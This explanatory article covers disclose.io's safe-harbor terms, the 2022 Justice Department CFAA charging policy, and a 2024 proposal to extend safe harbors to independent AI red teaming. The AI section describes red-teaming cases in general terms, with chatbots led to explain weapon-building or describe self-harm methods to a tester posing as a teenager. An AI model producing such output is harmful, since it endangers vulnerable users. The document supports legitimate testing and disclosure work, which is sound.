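# Casey Ellis, disclose.io and Legal Safe Harbor for Security and AI Research

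## Who is Casey Ellis, and how does disclose.io protect people who report security flaws?

Casey Ellis founded Bugcrowd, a company that connects outside hackers with organizations that want their systems tested, and co-founded disclose.io, an open-source project that writes standard legal terms for that kind of testing. The terms center on a safe harbor, which is an organization's promise not to take legal action against people who look for flaws in its systems, as long as they keep to stated conditions. The promise covers good-faith security research, which means testing for, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to improve security or safety. Since 2023, researchers have tried to get a similar promise from AI companies.

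### The legal risk of finding a flaw

People who find security flaws often have no contract with the system's owner and no permission to look. In the United States, their most serious legal risk comes from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), the main anti-hacking law, which allows both criminal charges and private lawsuits over unauthorized access to a computer. If a customer changes one digit in a web address and sees a stranger's invoice, the company can argue that the access was unauthorized, even if the customer meant no harm.

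Copyright law adds a second danger. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Since copyright protects almost all software, a researcher who defeats a device's encryption to inspect its code can face a claim without having pirated anything. A company's terms of service, its contract with users, also often forbid probing or scanning. The company can enforce them by closing the researcher's account or suing.

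Other countries have similar problems. When disclose.io launched in 2018, TNW gave the example of an 18-year-old in Budapest who found a way to change the price of a transit ticket using the developer tools in an ordinary browser. The transport authority called the police. Stories like this produce what lawyers call a chilling effect, where people avoid doing or reporting lawful, useful research for fear of the consequences.

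Companies that wanted security reports began to publish rules for them. A vulnerability disclosure policy (VDP) explains how outsiders may test an organization's systems and where to send what they find. A bug bounty also pays for valid reports. Neither gives researchers legal protection by itself. The security company Rapid7 (2018) said its own process accepted reports but didn't authorize anyone to probe its systems, so it gave researchers no guarantees about liability. Rapid7 thought every organization should have at least a process like this, and said the vast majority did not.

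### Bugcrowd and the start of disclose.io

Ellis does not claim to have invented VDPs or bounties. In *Crowdsourced Security & Vulnerability Disclosure with Casey Ellis*, a 2023 Delinea podcast interview, Ellis called them "prior art" and described Bugcrowd's contribution, then almost 11 years old, as a platform that matches a large pool of hackers to many companies' problems at once.

Other organizations do the policy work. Bugcrowd belongs to the Hacking Policy Council, which launched in April 2023 at the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law and also includes Google, Microsoft, Intel and Bugcrowd's competitor HackerOne. The council files comments with governments on rules that affect security research. In 2026 Ellis joined the board of the Security Research Legal Defense Fund, a nonprofit that helps pay for lawyers when good-faith researchers face legal threats. Ellis has a commercial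 interest in much of this because Bugcrowd sells the service of running disclosure programs, as he told Delinea's host.

Bugcrowd launched disclose.io on August 2, 2018, with Amit Elazari, then a doctoral candidate at the University of California, Berkeley, who specialized in the contracts behind bug bounties. In the launch announcement (Bugcrowd, 2018), Elazari complained that companies usually left safe-harbor language out of those contracts, mostly without meaning to. A company could therefore invite hackers in and keep every right to sue them. The project merged earlier attempts to fix this: a disclosure framework by Bugcrowd and the law firm CipherLaw, Elazari's #legalbugbounty campaign, and terms that Dropbox had written. The drafters wanted text that was legally complete, protected program owners as well as researchers, and was easy to follow without legal training or fluent English.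 About 18 companies already used such language at launch.

The US government was building templates over the same years. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template* for federal agencies, drawing on policies from the General Services Administration and the Defense Department and on a 2016 working group at the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. Much of the wording in the disclose.io text will therefore look familiar to anyone who has read a federal disclosure policy.

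Volunteers run disclose.io, a Delaware nonprofit corporation that has not yet completed the steps to federal tax-exempt status. Besides the legal text, which anyone may copy for free, it offers a policy generator, a public directory of disclosure programs, an archive of legal threats against researchers, and a tool that finds the right security contact for a web domain or software package. Another tool, Vault, encrypts a researcher's report until a date set in advance, when the report becomes public regardless of what happens to the researcher or the company.

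### What the standard text promises

The safe harbor takes up less than a page. In the opening clause, the company declares that it considers research under the policy "authorized concerning any applicable anti-hacking laws" and promises not to start or support legal action over accidental, good-faith violations. The declaration protects researchers more than the promise alone would, since a promise not to sue leaves the legal claim intact. Liability under the CFAA depends on a lack of authorization, so an owner who grants permission in advance removes something the claim needs.

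In the next clause, on copyright, the company regards the research as authorized under anti-circumvention laws and agrees not to bring a claim over the bypassing of technology controls. The company then waives, "on a limited basis", any restriction in its terms of service or acceptable use policy that would interfere with the research. Without this waiver, those terms could still prohibit research that the policy authorizes. The template also provides that the policy prevails over any inconsistent terms.

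In the last commitment, the company promises to "take steps to make it known" that a researcher complied with the policy if a third party takes legal action against them. That could matter a good deal in court or in a conversation with a prosecutor, but the company does not offer to pay for a lawyer or cover damages. The text ends by stating that the safe harbor applies only to claims under the company's own control.

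In return the researcher takes on duties:

- Test only the systems in scope, and use only accounts that belong to the researcher or whose owner has given explicit permission.
- Avoid invading anyone's privacy, disrupting systems or destroying data.
- If a flaw opens the way to data, take the minimum needed to prove the point, and on meeting personal or proprietary information stop testing and report at once.
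- Report promptly, discuss the flaw only through the official channels, and give the company reasonable time to fix it before publishing. In its own policy disclose.io sets that time at 90 days or more.
- Make no extortionate demands.

A researcher who is unsure whether some step fits the policy should file a report and ask before going further.

*Leading Cybersecurity NGO and NYU TLP Clinic Collaborate to Improve Protections* (Shim and Chen, 2024) describes how law students at New York University revised the text to reflect *Van Buren*, the 2021 Supreme Court decision that narrowed the CFAA. The students also drafted an agreement that researchers can adapt and propose to an organization when they report a flaw. The agreement could help most when the organization has no policy, provided it agrees to the terms.

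### Permission to report and permission to test

Policies vary widely, and disclose.io grades them on a six-level scale called diostatus. The table below lists the levels from the official summary, *Framework — Maturity (diostatus)*. The last column shows how many of the Fortune 100, the hundred largest US companies by revenue, are at each level. An unsigned audit, also called diostatus (2026), graded them on June 21, 2026.

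| Level | What the organization has published | What a researcher gets | Fortune 100 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, Not Present | No contact and no policy | Nothing | 28 |
| 1, Contact Only | A security contact | Someone to write to | 12 |
| 2, Basic VDP | A policy and a reporting channel | A known process, no legal protection | 26 |
| 3, Partial Safe Harbor | A promise not to take legal action | Protection for reporting | 25 |
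| 4, Full Safe Harbor | Permission to test, with exemptions from specific laws | Protection for testing within scope | 9 |
| 5, Full Safe Harbor + CVD | Level 4 plus a public timetable for coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) | The same, plus a date by which the flaw can become public | 0 |

The step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters most legally. Under a partial safe harbor, a person who already knows about a flaw can report it without expecting a lawsuit from that company, but the protection may not cover how they found it. Pfizer, for instance, promises no legal action over research that follows its policy, though it says the policy does not "authorize or encourage any actions" and tells readers not to run automated tests. Meta, at Level 4, explicitly authorizes testing under the CFAA and waives both DMCA claims over bypassing its protections and any conflicting terms of service. Procter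 & Gamble and the financial company TIAA reach the same level by using the disclose.io clauses almost word for word.

*The disclose.io Maturity Model*, a post on the project's blog, advises researchers to document everything and proceed carefully at Level 2. It suggests that from Level 3 up, they can spend effort without "carrying the legal risk" themselves. This overstates the protection at Level 3, where, according to the project's own framework pages, researchers can still face copyright and terms-of-service claims and have no explicit authorization to test.

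### When the records sit on someone else's server

Suppose a retailer has adopted the standard text. A researcher testing its customer portal with a personal account follows a link to a file of other customers' names and addresses. The file is on the servers of a billing contractor that has published no policy.

The researcher's first duty is to stop, keep only what is needed to prove the flaw, and report it to the retailer through its official channel. The researcher is then well protected against the retailer, which authorized testing of the portal, waived its copyright and contract objections, and promised not to sue if the last click went out of scope by honest mistake.

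The contractor has promised nothing, so it can still bring its own CFAA claim or go to the police. The retailer's remaining commitment is to make known that the researcher complied with the policy, but it is unclear whether the researcher did. The template covers assets that the retailer owns, operates or maintains, and excludes equipment that participating parties do not own. If the retailer manages the storage itself on rented machines, the storage fits both the coverage and the exclusion. If the contractor runs everything, the file was probably out of scope, and the retailer may be unable to say that the researcher complied.

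The retailer could have prevented most of this. CISA's *Guide to Vulnerability Reporting* advises organizations to ask their vendors whether they will authorize testing and, if a vendor refuses, to mark its systems clearly as out of scope. The disclose.io template for bug bounties similarly limits protection to listed assets for which the organization "can legally authorize security testing", so a researcher would at least know where the protection stops.

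The retailer's promise does not bind the customers whose records leaked or state and federal prosecutors, though the Justice Department adopted its own policy on good-faith research in 2022.

### Who has adopted it

Two surveys of the Fortune 100 from June 2026 found roughly the same number of companies that accept reports of security flaws. *Dozens of America's largest companies have no simple way to report*, from this week in security, found that 65 had a VDP or a bug bounty and about 30 had no clear way to report a flaw. Nearly three-quarters lacked a security.txt file, the text file at a standard web address where researchers look first for a contact. The diostatus audit put 60 companies at Level 2 or above. It also checked for legal promises and found that only 34 companies offered any safe harbor, and only nine offered a full one.

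The count of nine is a rough estimate, because the audit contains errors. It lists Tesla at Level 4 and Lockheed Martin at Level 3, but its own notes support Level 3 and Level 5 respectively. For the American insurer Nationwide, it quotes the policy of the unrelated British building society of the same name. It puts Microsoft at Level 2 but cites the company's bounty safe harbor page as evidence. A first pass by diostatus (2026), dated one day earlier, found one company with a full safe harbor, largely because only 22 of its hundred grades came from reading a policy. Full safe harbor is clearly a minority practice among the largest US companies, but the audit is too unreliable for a much more precise estimate.

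Smaller companies probably do worse. Rapid7 (2021) found that VDPs were much less common below the top 100 of the Fortune 500. The disclose.io directory holds thousands of entries. One page from June 2026, *VDP Programs*, lists 25 organizations in alphabetical order, of which 19 are rated "Basic", two "Partial" and none "Full". One of the "Basic" entries lists a placeholder address at example.com as its contact.

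Governments now recommend safe harbors. On July 15, 2026, CISA published *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) with the National Security Agency (NSA) and cybersecurity agencies from Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. It tells software makers and online services to publish a VDP, set the widest possible scope for testing, avoid blanket non-disclosure agreements and include safe-harbor language. *Policy Pulse* (2026), the disclose.io newsletter, reported this under the headline "Five Governments, One Playbook", although the five agencies come from four countries.

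The guidance supports the project's general approach more than its specific wording. In CISA's sample clause, the supplier considers good-faith research authorized, will not "recommend or pursue legal action", and will make the authorization known if a third party sues. The clause does not mention copyright or waive the terms of service. A footnote lists the DMCA among the relevant anti-hacking laws, so the drafters may have meant "authorized" to cover it. But the drug company Eli Lilly uses nearly the same words, and diostatus graded them as a partial safe harbor. A company that copied only CISA's sample would probably get the same grade.

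### A promise that companies can decline to make

The promise is voluntary, so it protects researchers only where a company chooses to make it, and the companies that do are likely to be the ones least inclined to sue. According to diostatus, Marathon Petroleum has no reporting channel, and its terms of use forbid any attempt to probe or test its systems. The disclose.io text doesn't protect someone who finds a flaw there by accident. The template also doesn't oblige a company that adopts it to keep it.

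In *The disclose.io Maturity Model*, the project expects companies to improve their programs once anyone can look up their level and they can see what the next one requires. The steps are deliberately small. Moving from a bare contact to a basic policy is "a weekend of work", and moving from there to a partial safe harbor means a conversation with lawyers. The post reports that this has already happened on bug bounty platforms, where having a visible standard moved the market toward it.

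It gives no figures for that, and the platforms are a favorable sample because every company on one has already decided to invite hackers. Home Depot has moved the other way. It had a security.txt file in 2023 and, at some point, a reporting program hosted by an outside firm, but diostatus found both gone. A fair test of the bet would grade the same companies by the same method over several years. The two audits from June 2026 are a poor baseline for such a test because their results differed widely even though they were done a day apart.

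Legal mandates have a clearer record of producing policies. In 2020 CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to publish VDPs within 180 days. ITPro's *CISA launches security bug reporting program* reported that CISA then brought in Bugcrowd to help run a shared reporting platform for them. According to CISA's summary, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act extends a similar duty to all suppliers operating in the EU. But a duty to publish a policy need not include a duty to protect researchers, and the 26 Fortune 100 companies at Level 2 have policies without that protection. According to a later issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026), Latvia's Ministry of Defence opened a consultation on July 29, 2026, on a draft law that would permit researchers to probe the systems of essential service providers and critical infrastructure operators, within limits on what data they may access. The law would give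 researchers this permission even if the operator had never published a policy.

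## What did the US Justice Department change in 2022, and who is still at risk?

A company's safe harbor does not bind prosecutors. On May 19, 2022, the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. The instruction covers only the CFAA and federal prosecutors, so researchers can still face state charges, private lawsuits and claims under other laws. In a 2026 study, researchers who described their legal troubles brought up contract law more often than the CFAA.

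### What prosecutors have to do

The policy is section *9-48.000* of the Justice Manual, the US Department of Justice's handbook for federal prosecutors. A prosecutor who expects to have enough evidence for a CFAA conviction must still consider eight factors, such as the sensitivity of the system and the value of deterrence, before deciding whether to prosecute. Under the last factor, the prosecutor "should decline prosecution" if the evidence shows that the defendant intended to do good-faith security research and did so.

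Under the policy's definition, the person must access the computer "solely" to test for, investigate or correct a flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results primarily for security or safety. The department took this wording from the Register of Copyrights' October 2021 recommendation for an exemption to DMCA Section 1201. The wording leaves much to judgment. A test that crashes a fragile server can still qualify if it was designed to avoid harm. "Solely" is harder to apply to someone who also hopes to earn a bounty or build a reputation.

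A prosecutor must consult the department's specialists, the Computer Crime and Intellectual Property Section (CCIPS), before charging anyone under the CFAA. An office that wants to go against a formal written recommendation from CCIPS must first inform the Deputy Attorney General's office, and for some charges it needs that office's approval. This may protect researchers as much as the definition does, because a prosecutor who has misunderstood an ordinary web request must explain their reasoning to people who handle such cases all the time.

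The protection comes late in the process, though. During an investigation, the manual recommends consulting a specialist in the local district as "best practice" but doesn't require it. Agents could seize a researcher's laptops long before prosecutors have to consult CCIPS about charges.

### *Van Buren* and the terms of service

The CFAA prohibits accessing a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds" a person's authorization. Prosecutors had sometimes argued that people exceeded their authorization whenever they broke the rules for using a computer. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, had taken money to look up a license plate in a database he was allowed to use for police work. The Court held that he did not violate the CFAA, even though his reason was improper, because he was entitled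 to access the record. Under the ruling, people exceed their authorization when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases.

The Court left open whether only code can put something off limits or a written rule can too. The 2022 policy mostly settles this for federal prosecutors. They may charge someone with exceeding authorized access only if code or configuration divides the computer into areas, the person entered an area they had no right to enter under any conditions, and they knew the facts that made the entry unauthorized. A contract matters if it bans someone from a particular file or account altogether. Breaking a public website's terms of service is never enough by itself. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* lists embellishing a dating profile and paying bills at work as examples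 of conduct that does not by itself justify charges.

If a company sends a researcher an unambiguous cease-and-desist letter, the department treats any further access as unauthorized once the researcher has received and understood it.

*Van Buren* binds the courts, so it helps people sued by companies under the CFAA as well as people charged by the government. But the decision doesn't consider good faith. A researcher who opens a stranger's account to prove that a flaw is real has entered an off-limits area, and the manual lists access to someone else's account as something prosecutors may charge. The research factor is their only instruction not to charge the researcher.

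The policy ends by stating that it creates no right "enforceable at law by a party to litigation with the United States". A defendant therefore could not get a case dismissed on the ground that the prosecutor had ignored that factor.

The policy replaced one from 2014 and took effect the day it was announced. A later administration could replace it just as quickly. The policy is very probably still in force in late 2026, although the department has not recently confirmed this. The Justice Manual, which prosecutors follow, still contained the 2022 text in May 2026, though the department has moved the press release to an archive of possibly outdated material.

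### How the policy came about

Leonard Bailey, former head of the Cybersecurity Unit in the department's Criminal Division, told the story in a keynote at the BSides Las Vegas conference in August 2026. The disclose.io blog summarized the talk in *How Hackers Helped the DOJ Protect Security Researchers* (2026).

Bailey's account starts in 2012 with the felony CFAA case against Aaron Swartz, a programmer and activist who had downloaded academic articles in bulk and who died by suicide before trial. Researchers and prosecutors then started to talk. Everyone felt heard at an early meeting, which Bailey called a "kumbaya moment", but nothing changed. Progress came from months of weekly phone calls in which the two sides tried to work out where research ends and crime begins. They had smaller successes along the way, including the renewal of the DMCA exemption for security research.

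Bailey said the policy had "many, many parents". The summary does not list Ellis or disclose.io among them. Bailey mentioned disclose.io at the end of the talk as one of four efforts that listeners could join.

The policy also changed less than the announcement might suggest. Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said at the time that the department had "never been interested" in prosecuting good-faith research, and the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research*, described the policy as formalizing a longstanding position. "Never" is too strong, because in the early 2000s a federal court sentenced Bret McDanel to 16 months in prison in a case about a flaw in a webmail service. Still, the department's main achievement in 2022 was to put its position in writing and attach a procedure to it.

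### One tester in four situations

Suppose a company with no published disclosure policy runs a website where parents pay for school lunches. A parent notices that changing a number in a request brings up another family's address and balance.

**The parent reports it.** She opens one record to confirm the flaw, stops, and sends the company the steps to reproduce it. She knows the record belongs to someone else, so a prosecutor could probably establish a CFAA violation. But a federal prosecutor should decline to charge her, because she is testing a flaw, keeps the intrusion small, and uses the result to get the flaw fixed.

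**The parent threatens to publish the flaw unless the company pays her.** The policy gives extortion as its example of bad faith, so the research factor does not help her. Extortion is also a crime under other laws.

Companies do not always see the difference between these two. In 2022 four students in Malta reported flaws in FreeHour, a timetable app, gave the company 90 days to fix them, and asked whether they might qualify for a bounty. On legal advice, FreeHour reported the students to the police as a potential threat, partly because of the deadline and the question about a bounty. Police arrested three of the students and searched their homes.

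Even if the parent did everything right, a county prosecutor could still charge her under the state's computer crime law. The Justice Department's policy applies only to federal attorneys, who are also supposed to consider whether another jurisdiction could prosecute effectively if they decline.

Missouri came close to a case like this in October 2021, when Josh Renaud of the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* found teachers' personal data exposed on a state website. The newspaper held the story until the state had time to protect the data. The governor still publicly accused the reporter of hacking, and the county prosecutor took four months to end the matter. In Iowa, a contract did not protect two employees of the security firm Coalfire from arrest. A sheriff arrested them in 2019 during a break-in test that the state's own court system had ordered, and the burglary charges lasted until January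 2020.

**The company sues the parent.** It can claim breach of its terms of service and try a civil claim under the CFAA. The government's decision not to prosecute does not affect either claim. If she had bypassed a technical lock, she could also face a claim under DMCA Section 1201, and her defense might depend on an exemption that the Copyright Office has to renew periodically. According to *Policy Pulse*, petitions in the current round were due on August 24, 2026.

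*When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao, Sellars and colleagues, 2025) examines the danger that fraud laws also pose to research involving deception, such as fake accounts. The 2022 policy rules out a CFAA charge based only on a fake account, but it does not cover charges under fraud laws.

### Evidence that researchers are still afraid

The most detailed evidence comes from *Sticking their heads out above the parapets* (2026), a USENIX Security Symposium paper by Sunoo Park of New York University and Daniel R. Thomas of the University of Strathclyde. They interviewed 36 researchers in the United States and the United Kingdom who had personally dealt with legal risk and who discussed 130 projects and incidents from more than three decades. Park and Thomas also spoke to eight professionals, including lawyers, who had together helped thousands of researchers.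 The interviews took 54 hours and ran from November 2024 to January 2026, according to *Above the Parapets* (2026), a disclose.io article about the study.

*The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) found that contract law was by far the risk researchers cited most often, followed by the CFAA, the DMCA, defamation, the UK's Computer Misuse Act and fraud. Researchers had abandoned projects and avoided whole areas of work. Some had kept flaws secret because they were afraid to report them. One was offered a large sum for a stockpile of such flaws and considered it before declining.

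The study shows how legal fear affects people, but it cannot show how common the fear is. Park and Thomas chose people who had already faced legal risk, and they warn that their data does not support quantitative comparison. *Above the Parapets* nevertheless reports that stockpiling is happening "at scale", which 36 interviews can't establish. The study also doesn't test the 2022 policy, because many of the incidents are much older. It does suggest why the policy may not have reassured everyone. Interviewees doubted that recent improvements would last, since many rest on informal decisions or nonbinding guidance.

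Doe and Whittaker (2026) surveyed 90 security researchers and 22 journalists for *Under Pressure*, and 52% of the researchers had received a legal threat. Most people who received one did not retract or change their work, but 44% of all respondents said that fear of threats had affected what they did. These figures are rough because the survey was open to anyone who saw it advertised, so people who had been threatened may well be overrepresented.

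The disclose.io archive, *Research Threats* (2026), lists 75 confirmed incidents from 2000 to May 2026. Seven are dated after the policy, and none of these involves a US federal charge. This is only weak evidence that the policy worked, because federal charges were also rare in the archive before 2022.

The later entries show that civil threats continued. In 2024 the city of Columbus, Ohio, sued Connor Goodwolf, who had told reporters how much personal data a ransomware gang had stolen from the city. Columbus sought $25,000 in damages and obtained a restraining order that stopped Goodwolf from discussing the stolen data. Goodwolf had examined files the gang had leaked, so even broad permission to test the city's systems might not have helped.

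The archive is a collection of stories more than a dataset. *disclose.io/threats* (2026) includes only cases that became public, according to its maintainers, so it leaves out anyone who signed a non-disclosure agreement or quietly gave in. It has no incidents dated 2025, probably because nobody added any. Some dates are wrong. For example, the Budapest transit case appears under 2019, although its entry describes protests in July 2017. Other entries only loosely fit the category, such as a dispute with the chip designer Arm over domain names containing "arm".

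### What a lawyer can change

Many threats never reach court. Of the people in Doe and Whittaker's survey who reported legal threats, 69% had received a formal demand or letter, while only 8% reported a lawsuit. A lawyer can help at that stage, and one told Park and Thomas that "our mere appearing" is often enough to make a company back down. Researchers who hired their own lawyers were overwhelmingly positive about it. Those who relied on a university's lawyers had mixed experiences, and one participant pointed out that those lawyers are there to protect the university.

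The Security Research Legal Defense Fund can help with legal costs, so a researcher without an employer's backing may be able to respond to a legal threat instead of deleting their work. The fund cannot stop a company from suing or a state from bringing charges.

### Writing the protection into law

Several European countries have gone further and changed their statutes. Belgium's April 2024 cybersecurity law sets conditions for good-faith research, building on protections in an earlier whistleblower law, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Protecting Good Faith Security Research*. The law requires researchers to act without intent to harm, do no more than needed to verify the flaw, and report it quickly. Portugal now exempts research from punishment if it meets certain conditions. Malta, where police arrested the FreeHour students, provided in April 2025 that researchers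 taking part in coordinated disclosure do not violate its law on unauthorized access.

Latvia's 2026 draft law would stop organizations from using their own program terms to narrow researchers' right to test, but other parts of it are badly designed. *Policy Pulse* points out that the operative text does not mention intent. Protection depends partly on whether the test overburdened the system or put its security at risk, so a careful researcher could lose protection because a server was fragile. An explanatory note also forbids exploiting a flaw to check how serious it is. The draft leaves Latvia's Criminal Law unchanged. The note argues that permitted research would not be a crime, but that argument does not bind prosecutors or courts. The consultation was due to close on August 28, 2026.

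The UK proposal is much narrower. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* described it in May 2026, citing unnamed people briefed by the government. The defence would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to be British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council, do the work personally, and stop as soon as they found a flaw, before confirming it was real. About 300 people hold the accreditation.

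The figure disclose.io has used, 300 of 69,600 researchers, is a little misleading. The larger number is roughly the whole workforce of the British cybersecurity sector, so it includes many people who never look for flaws in other people's systems and leaves out hobbyists and academics who do. The accreditation rule would exclude nearly all of them anyway. The Home Office told The Record that it was still refining the proposal.

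### Should prosecutors decide?

British governments have worried that a broad defence would help criminals. Patrick Vallance recommended a statutory defence in a 2023 review, but as a minister in January 2025 he rejected amendments that he said could "inadvertently create a loophole", according to RUSI, a London defence think tank. A prosecutor can consider all the facts of a case, including what the person did with the data and whether they first claimed to be doing research after an arrest. Legislators have to define the defence in advance, and if they are nervous they may define it very narrowly. The American policy has no nationality or accreditation requirement and covers far more than scanning. The Justice Department also issued it within a year of *Van Buren*, while Britain announced its review in May 2021 and was still working on proposals five years later.

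The argument for a statute is that researchers need to know whether their work is legal before they start. The Record reported that a senior British police officer told a researcher not to worry about having accessed a criminal's network, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. The officer may have been right, but researchers and industry groups replied that a business can't get insurance or instruct its staff based on such an assurance. A statute also binds courts, and a new attorney general can't withdraw it. In response to fears that a statute would create loopholes, industry representatives say that countries with less restrictive laws have not reported trouble prosecuting criminals.

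The case for a statute is stronger, provided the statute is at least as broad as the US policy. The UK proposal, as The Record describes it, is not that broad. Even a good criminal defence would leave researchers exposed to the contract claims that Park and Thomas's interviewees mentioned most. Only a law that also limits private lawsuits, or a promise from the lunch-payment company not to sue, would protect the parent from the company's lawsuit.

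## Can the same protection cover independent testing of AI systems?

In December 2023 the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that includes Bugcrowd, asked governments to "clarify and extend legal protections for independent AI red teaming". AI red teaming means trying to make an AI system behave in unwanted ways to find its flaws. The council also thought the customs of security research should eventually apply to reports of AI misalignment. Under those customs, researchers would give a company time to fix a problem before publishing, and the company would not retaliate. Ellis sits on the council's advisory committee.

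Three months later, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) quoted that statement and drafted two promises that AI companies could make without waiting for a government to act. Ellis is not one of the paper's 23 authors. The first promise, not to sue researchers, closely follows the security model. The second is not to suspend researchers' accounts, because an AI company can use a suspension to stop research without going to court.

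### Why AI testing fits the old model badly

Anti-hacking law is about access. Someone who persuades a chatbot to explain how to build a weapon has typed a request into a box meant for requests. They haven't opened a stranger's account or a forbidden file, and the flaw they found is the chatbot's answer.

The request usually breaks a contract, though. AI companies' usage policies ban attempts to obtain hate speech, abusive images and other harmful output, and breaking the usage policy also breaks the terms of service. A researcher therefore has to break the policy to test whether a model will produce such output.

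The company also controls access to the model. Longpre and colleagues point out that most leading models require an account, unlike search engines, and that outsiders can't see what a model tells other users, whereas many social media posts are public. Models with downloadable weights are an exception. Researchers could run Meta's Llama 2 on their own machines, where nobody could cut off their access, which was one reason so much testing concentrated on it.

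### What the 2024 review found

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere, and found that none offered a full legal safe harbor for research into model behavior. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had made promises to security researchers, but Anthropic and Meta each reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether someone had acted in good faith. Cohere allowed adversarial testing if the tester reported the results, but did not promise not to sue.

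Enforcement of usage policies was hard to predict. Only OpenAI and Anthropic described theirs in any detail, and only Google and Inflection gave users some reason for blocking a request. The authors found an appeals process at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

To the authors' knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. The authors withheld most details to keep the researchers anonymous, but they did describe the case of their co-author Reid Southen, an artist who showed that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted material. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or refund, which cost Southen hundreds of dollars. Blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account. In its terms, Midjourney warned users that if they knowingly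 infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

The evidence of a wider chilling effect comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. Some of them said that people delayed work, shared findings only with close contacts, or chose milder topics, such as text attacks instead of offensive images. The authors call this an imperfect sample because it leaves out anyone who was too worried to start. It also consists largely of people who wanted the rules changed. The review of company policies is much stronger evidence because anyone could check it against the published terms.

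### The promise not to sue

An open letter published with the paper in March 2024 asked companies for these protections, and over 350 researchers and advocates signed it. Many AI companies had already pledged at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems.

The proposed legal safe harbor has four specific commitments. The table sets them beside the disclose.io text, *Safe Harbor*.

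| Legal risk | disclose.io | 2024 proposal for AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-hacking law | Authorizes the research; no legal action over accidental, good-faith violations of the policy | Authorizes the research under the CFAA or similar state laws |
| Bypassing technical locks | Authorizes the research; no claim for circumvention | No DMCA claim for circumvention |
| Terms of service and usage policies | Waives restrictions that would interfere with security research | Waives restrictions that would prohibit the model research |
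| Legal action by someone else | Company makes known that the researcher complied with the policy | Company makes known that the researcher acted in good faith |

The two texts are clearly related, although the paper does not credit disclose.io with the wording. It cites HackerOne and earlier legal research for existing safe-harbor language. It also acknowledges feedback from Amit Elazari, who helped launch disclose.io, and cites the project's archive of legal threats.

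The disclose.io text covers accidental violations of the policy, while the AI proposal protects researchers who comply with it. A researcher who misreads the scope rules would therefore probably prefer the disclose.io wording.

The AI proposal has a better answer to who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider the most important condition of a legal safe harbor to be that the company is not the sole judge. In *What is Safe Harbor?*, disclose.io describes protection for people acting in good faith "as the recipient defines it", where the recipient is the organization that gets the report. That phrase comes from an explanatory page and isn't in the safe-harbor clause, so its legal effect may be small. But having someone other than the company judge good faith matters more for AI. An AI company may face months of bad publicity over a finding it can't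 fully fix, so it has more reason to decide that the researcher acted in bad faith than a retailer that has fixed an exposed database and has little left to dispute.

### When the company closes the account

A psychologist wants to know whether a popular chatbot gives self-harm advice to teenagers. She poses as an unhappy 15-year-old in 200 conversations, varying the wording, and in nine of them the chatbot describes methods. The company's filter flags her account for seeking banned content, and the company closes it that evening.

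If the company has adopted the legal safe harbor, it won't sue her, and the Justice Department already tells federal prosecutors that breaking a website's terms is not enough for a CFAA charge. But she has lost access to the chatbot, which was always more likely than a lawsuit. She can't repeat the nine conversations to rule out a fluke, check whether the company's fix works, or continue any other research that depends on the account. The company has waived the rule against her prompts, but its terms may still let it close accounts without giving a reason.

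Longpre and colleagues therefore propose a technical safe harbor, in which the company makes "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research under its disclosure policy. The company would also commit to:

- not limiting research on the ground that it may be against the company's interests;
- running a research access program with independent, transparent and timely review of proposals;
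- offering a transparent appeal when it restricts an account for alleged misuse;
- reinstating researchers whom it has penalized for good-faith work.

In return, researchers would accept much the same duties as under the disclose.io text.

### Who decides which researchers to trust

The paper proposes two routes to fair access. Under the first, companies would let trusted universities, nonprofits or government bodies review researchers in advance. Each organization would get its own keys to the company's API, the interface through which software uses a model. It would choose the researchers and be responsible for any misuse traced to its keys. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data.

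The authors acknowledge that a company could undermine this arrangement by choosing very few partners or leaving out its critics. They suggest that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US program that gives researchers access to computing and data, should help select the partners.

The second route is for companies that don't want to share control over access. They would still decide who gets access, but they would publish their criteria, answer applicants by a deadline and explain refusals. A researcher whose account they suspended could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer.

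The paper's appendix combines the two. The psychologist would register her name, API key, university, topic and timetable before starting. When the filter flagged her account, the company would look up her registration and check that she belonged to a recognized institution, that the banned prompts matched her topic, and that she had not broken the disclosure rules. If it suspended her anyway, she could appeal and expect an answer within, say, 30 days.

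This would work well for the psychologist but badly for people without an institution. The company could suspend anyone who had not registered, and Southen, an artist who tested Midjourney independently, might have failed the affiliation check. The disclose.io safe harbor protects anyone who follows the rules, which suits a field with many self-taught hackers. The AI proposal's legal safe harbor works the same way, but its technical safe harbor partly depends on who the researcher is.

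### Could bad actors pose as researchers?

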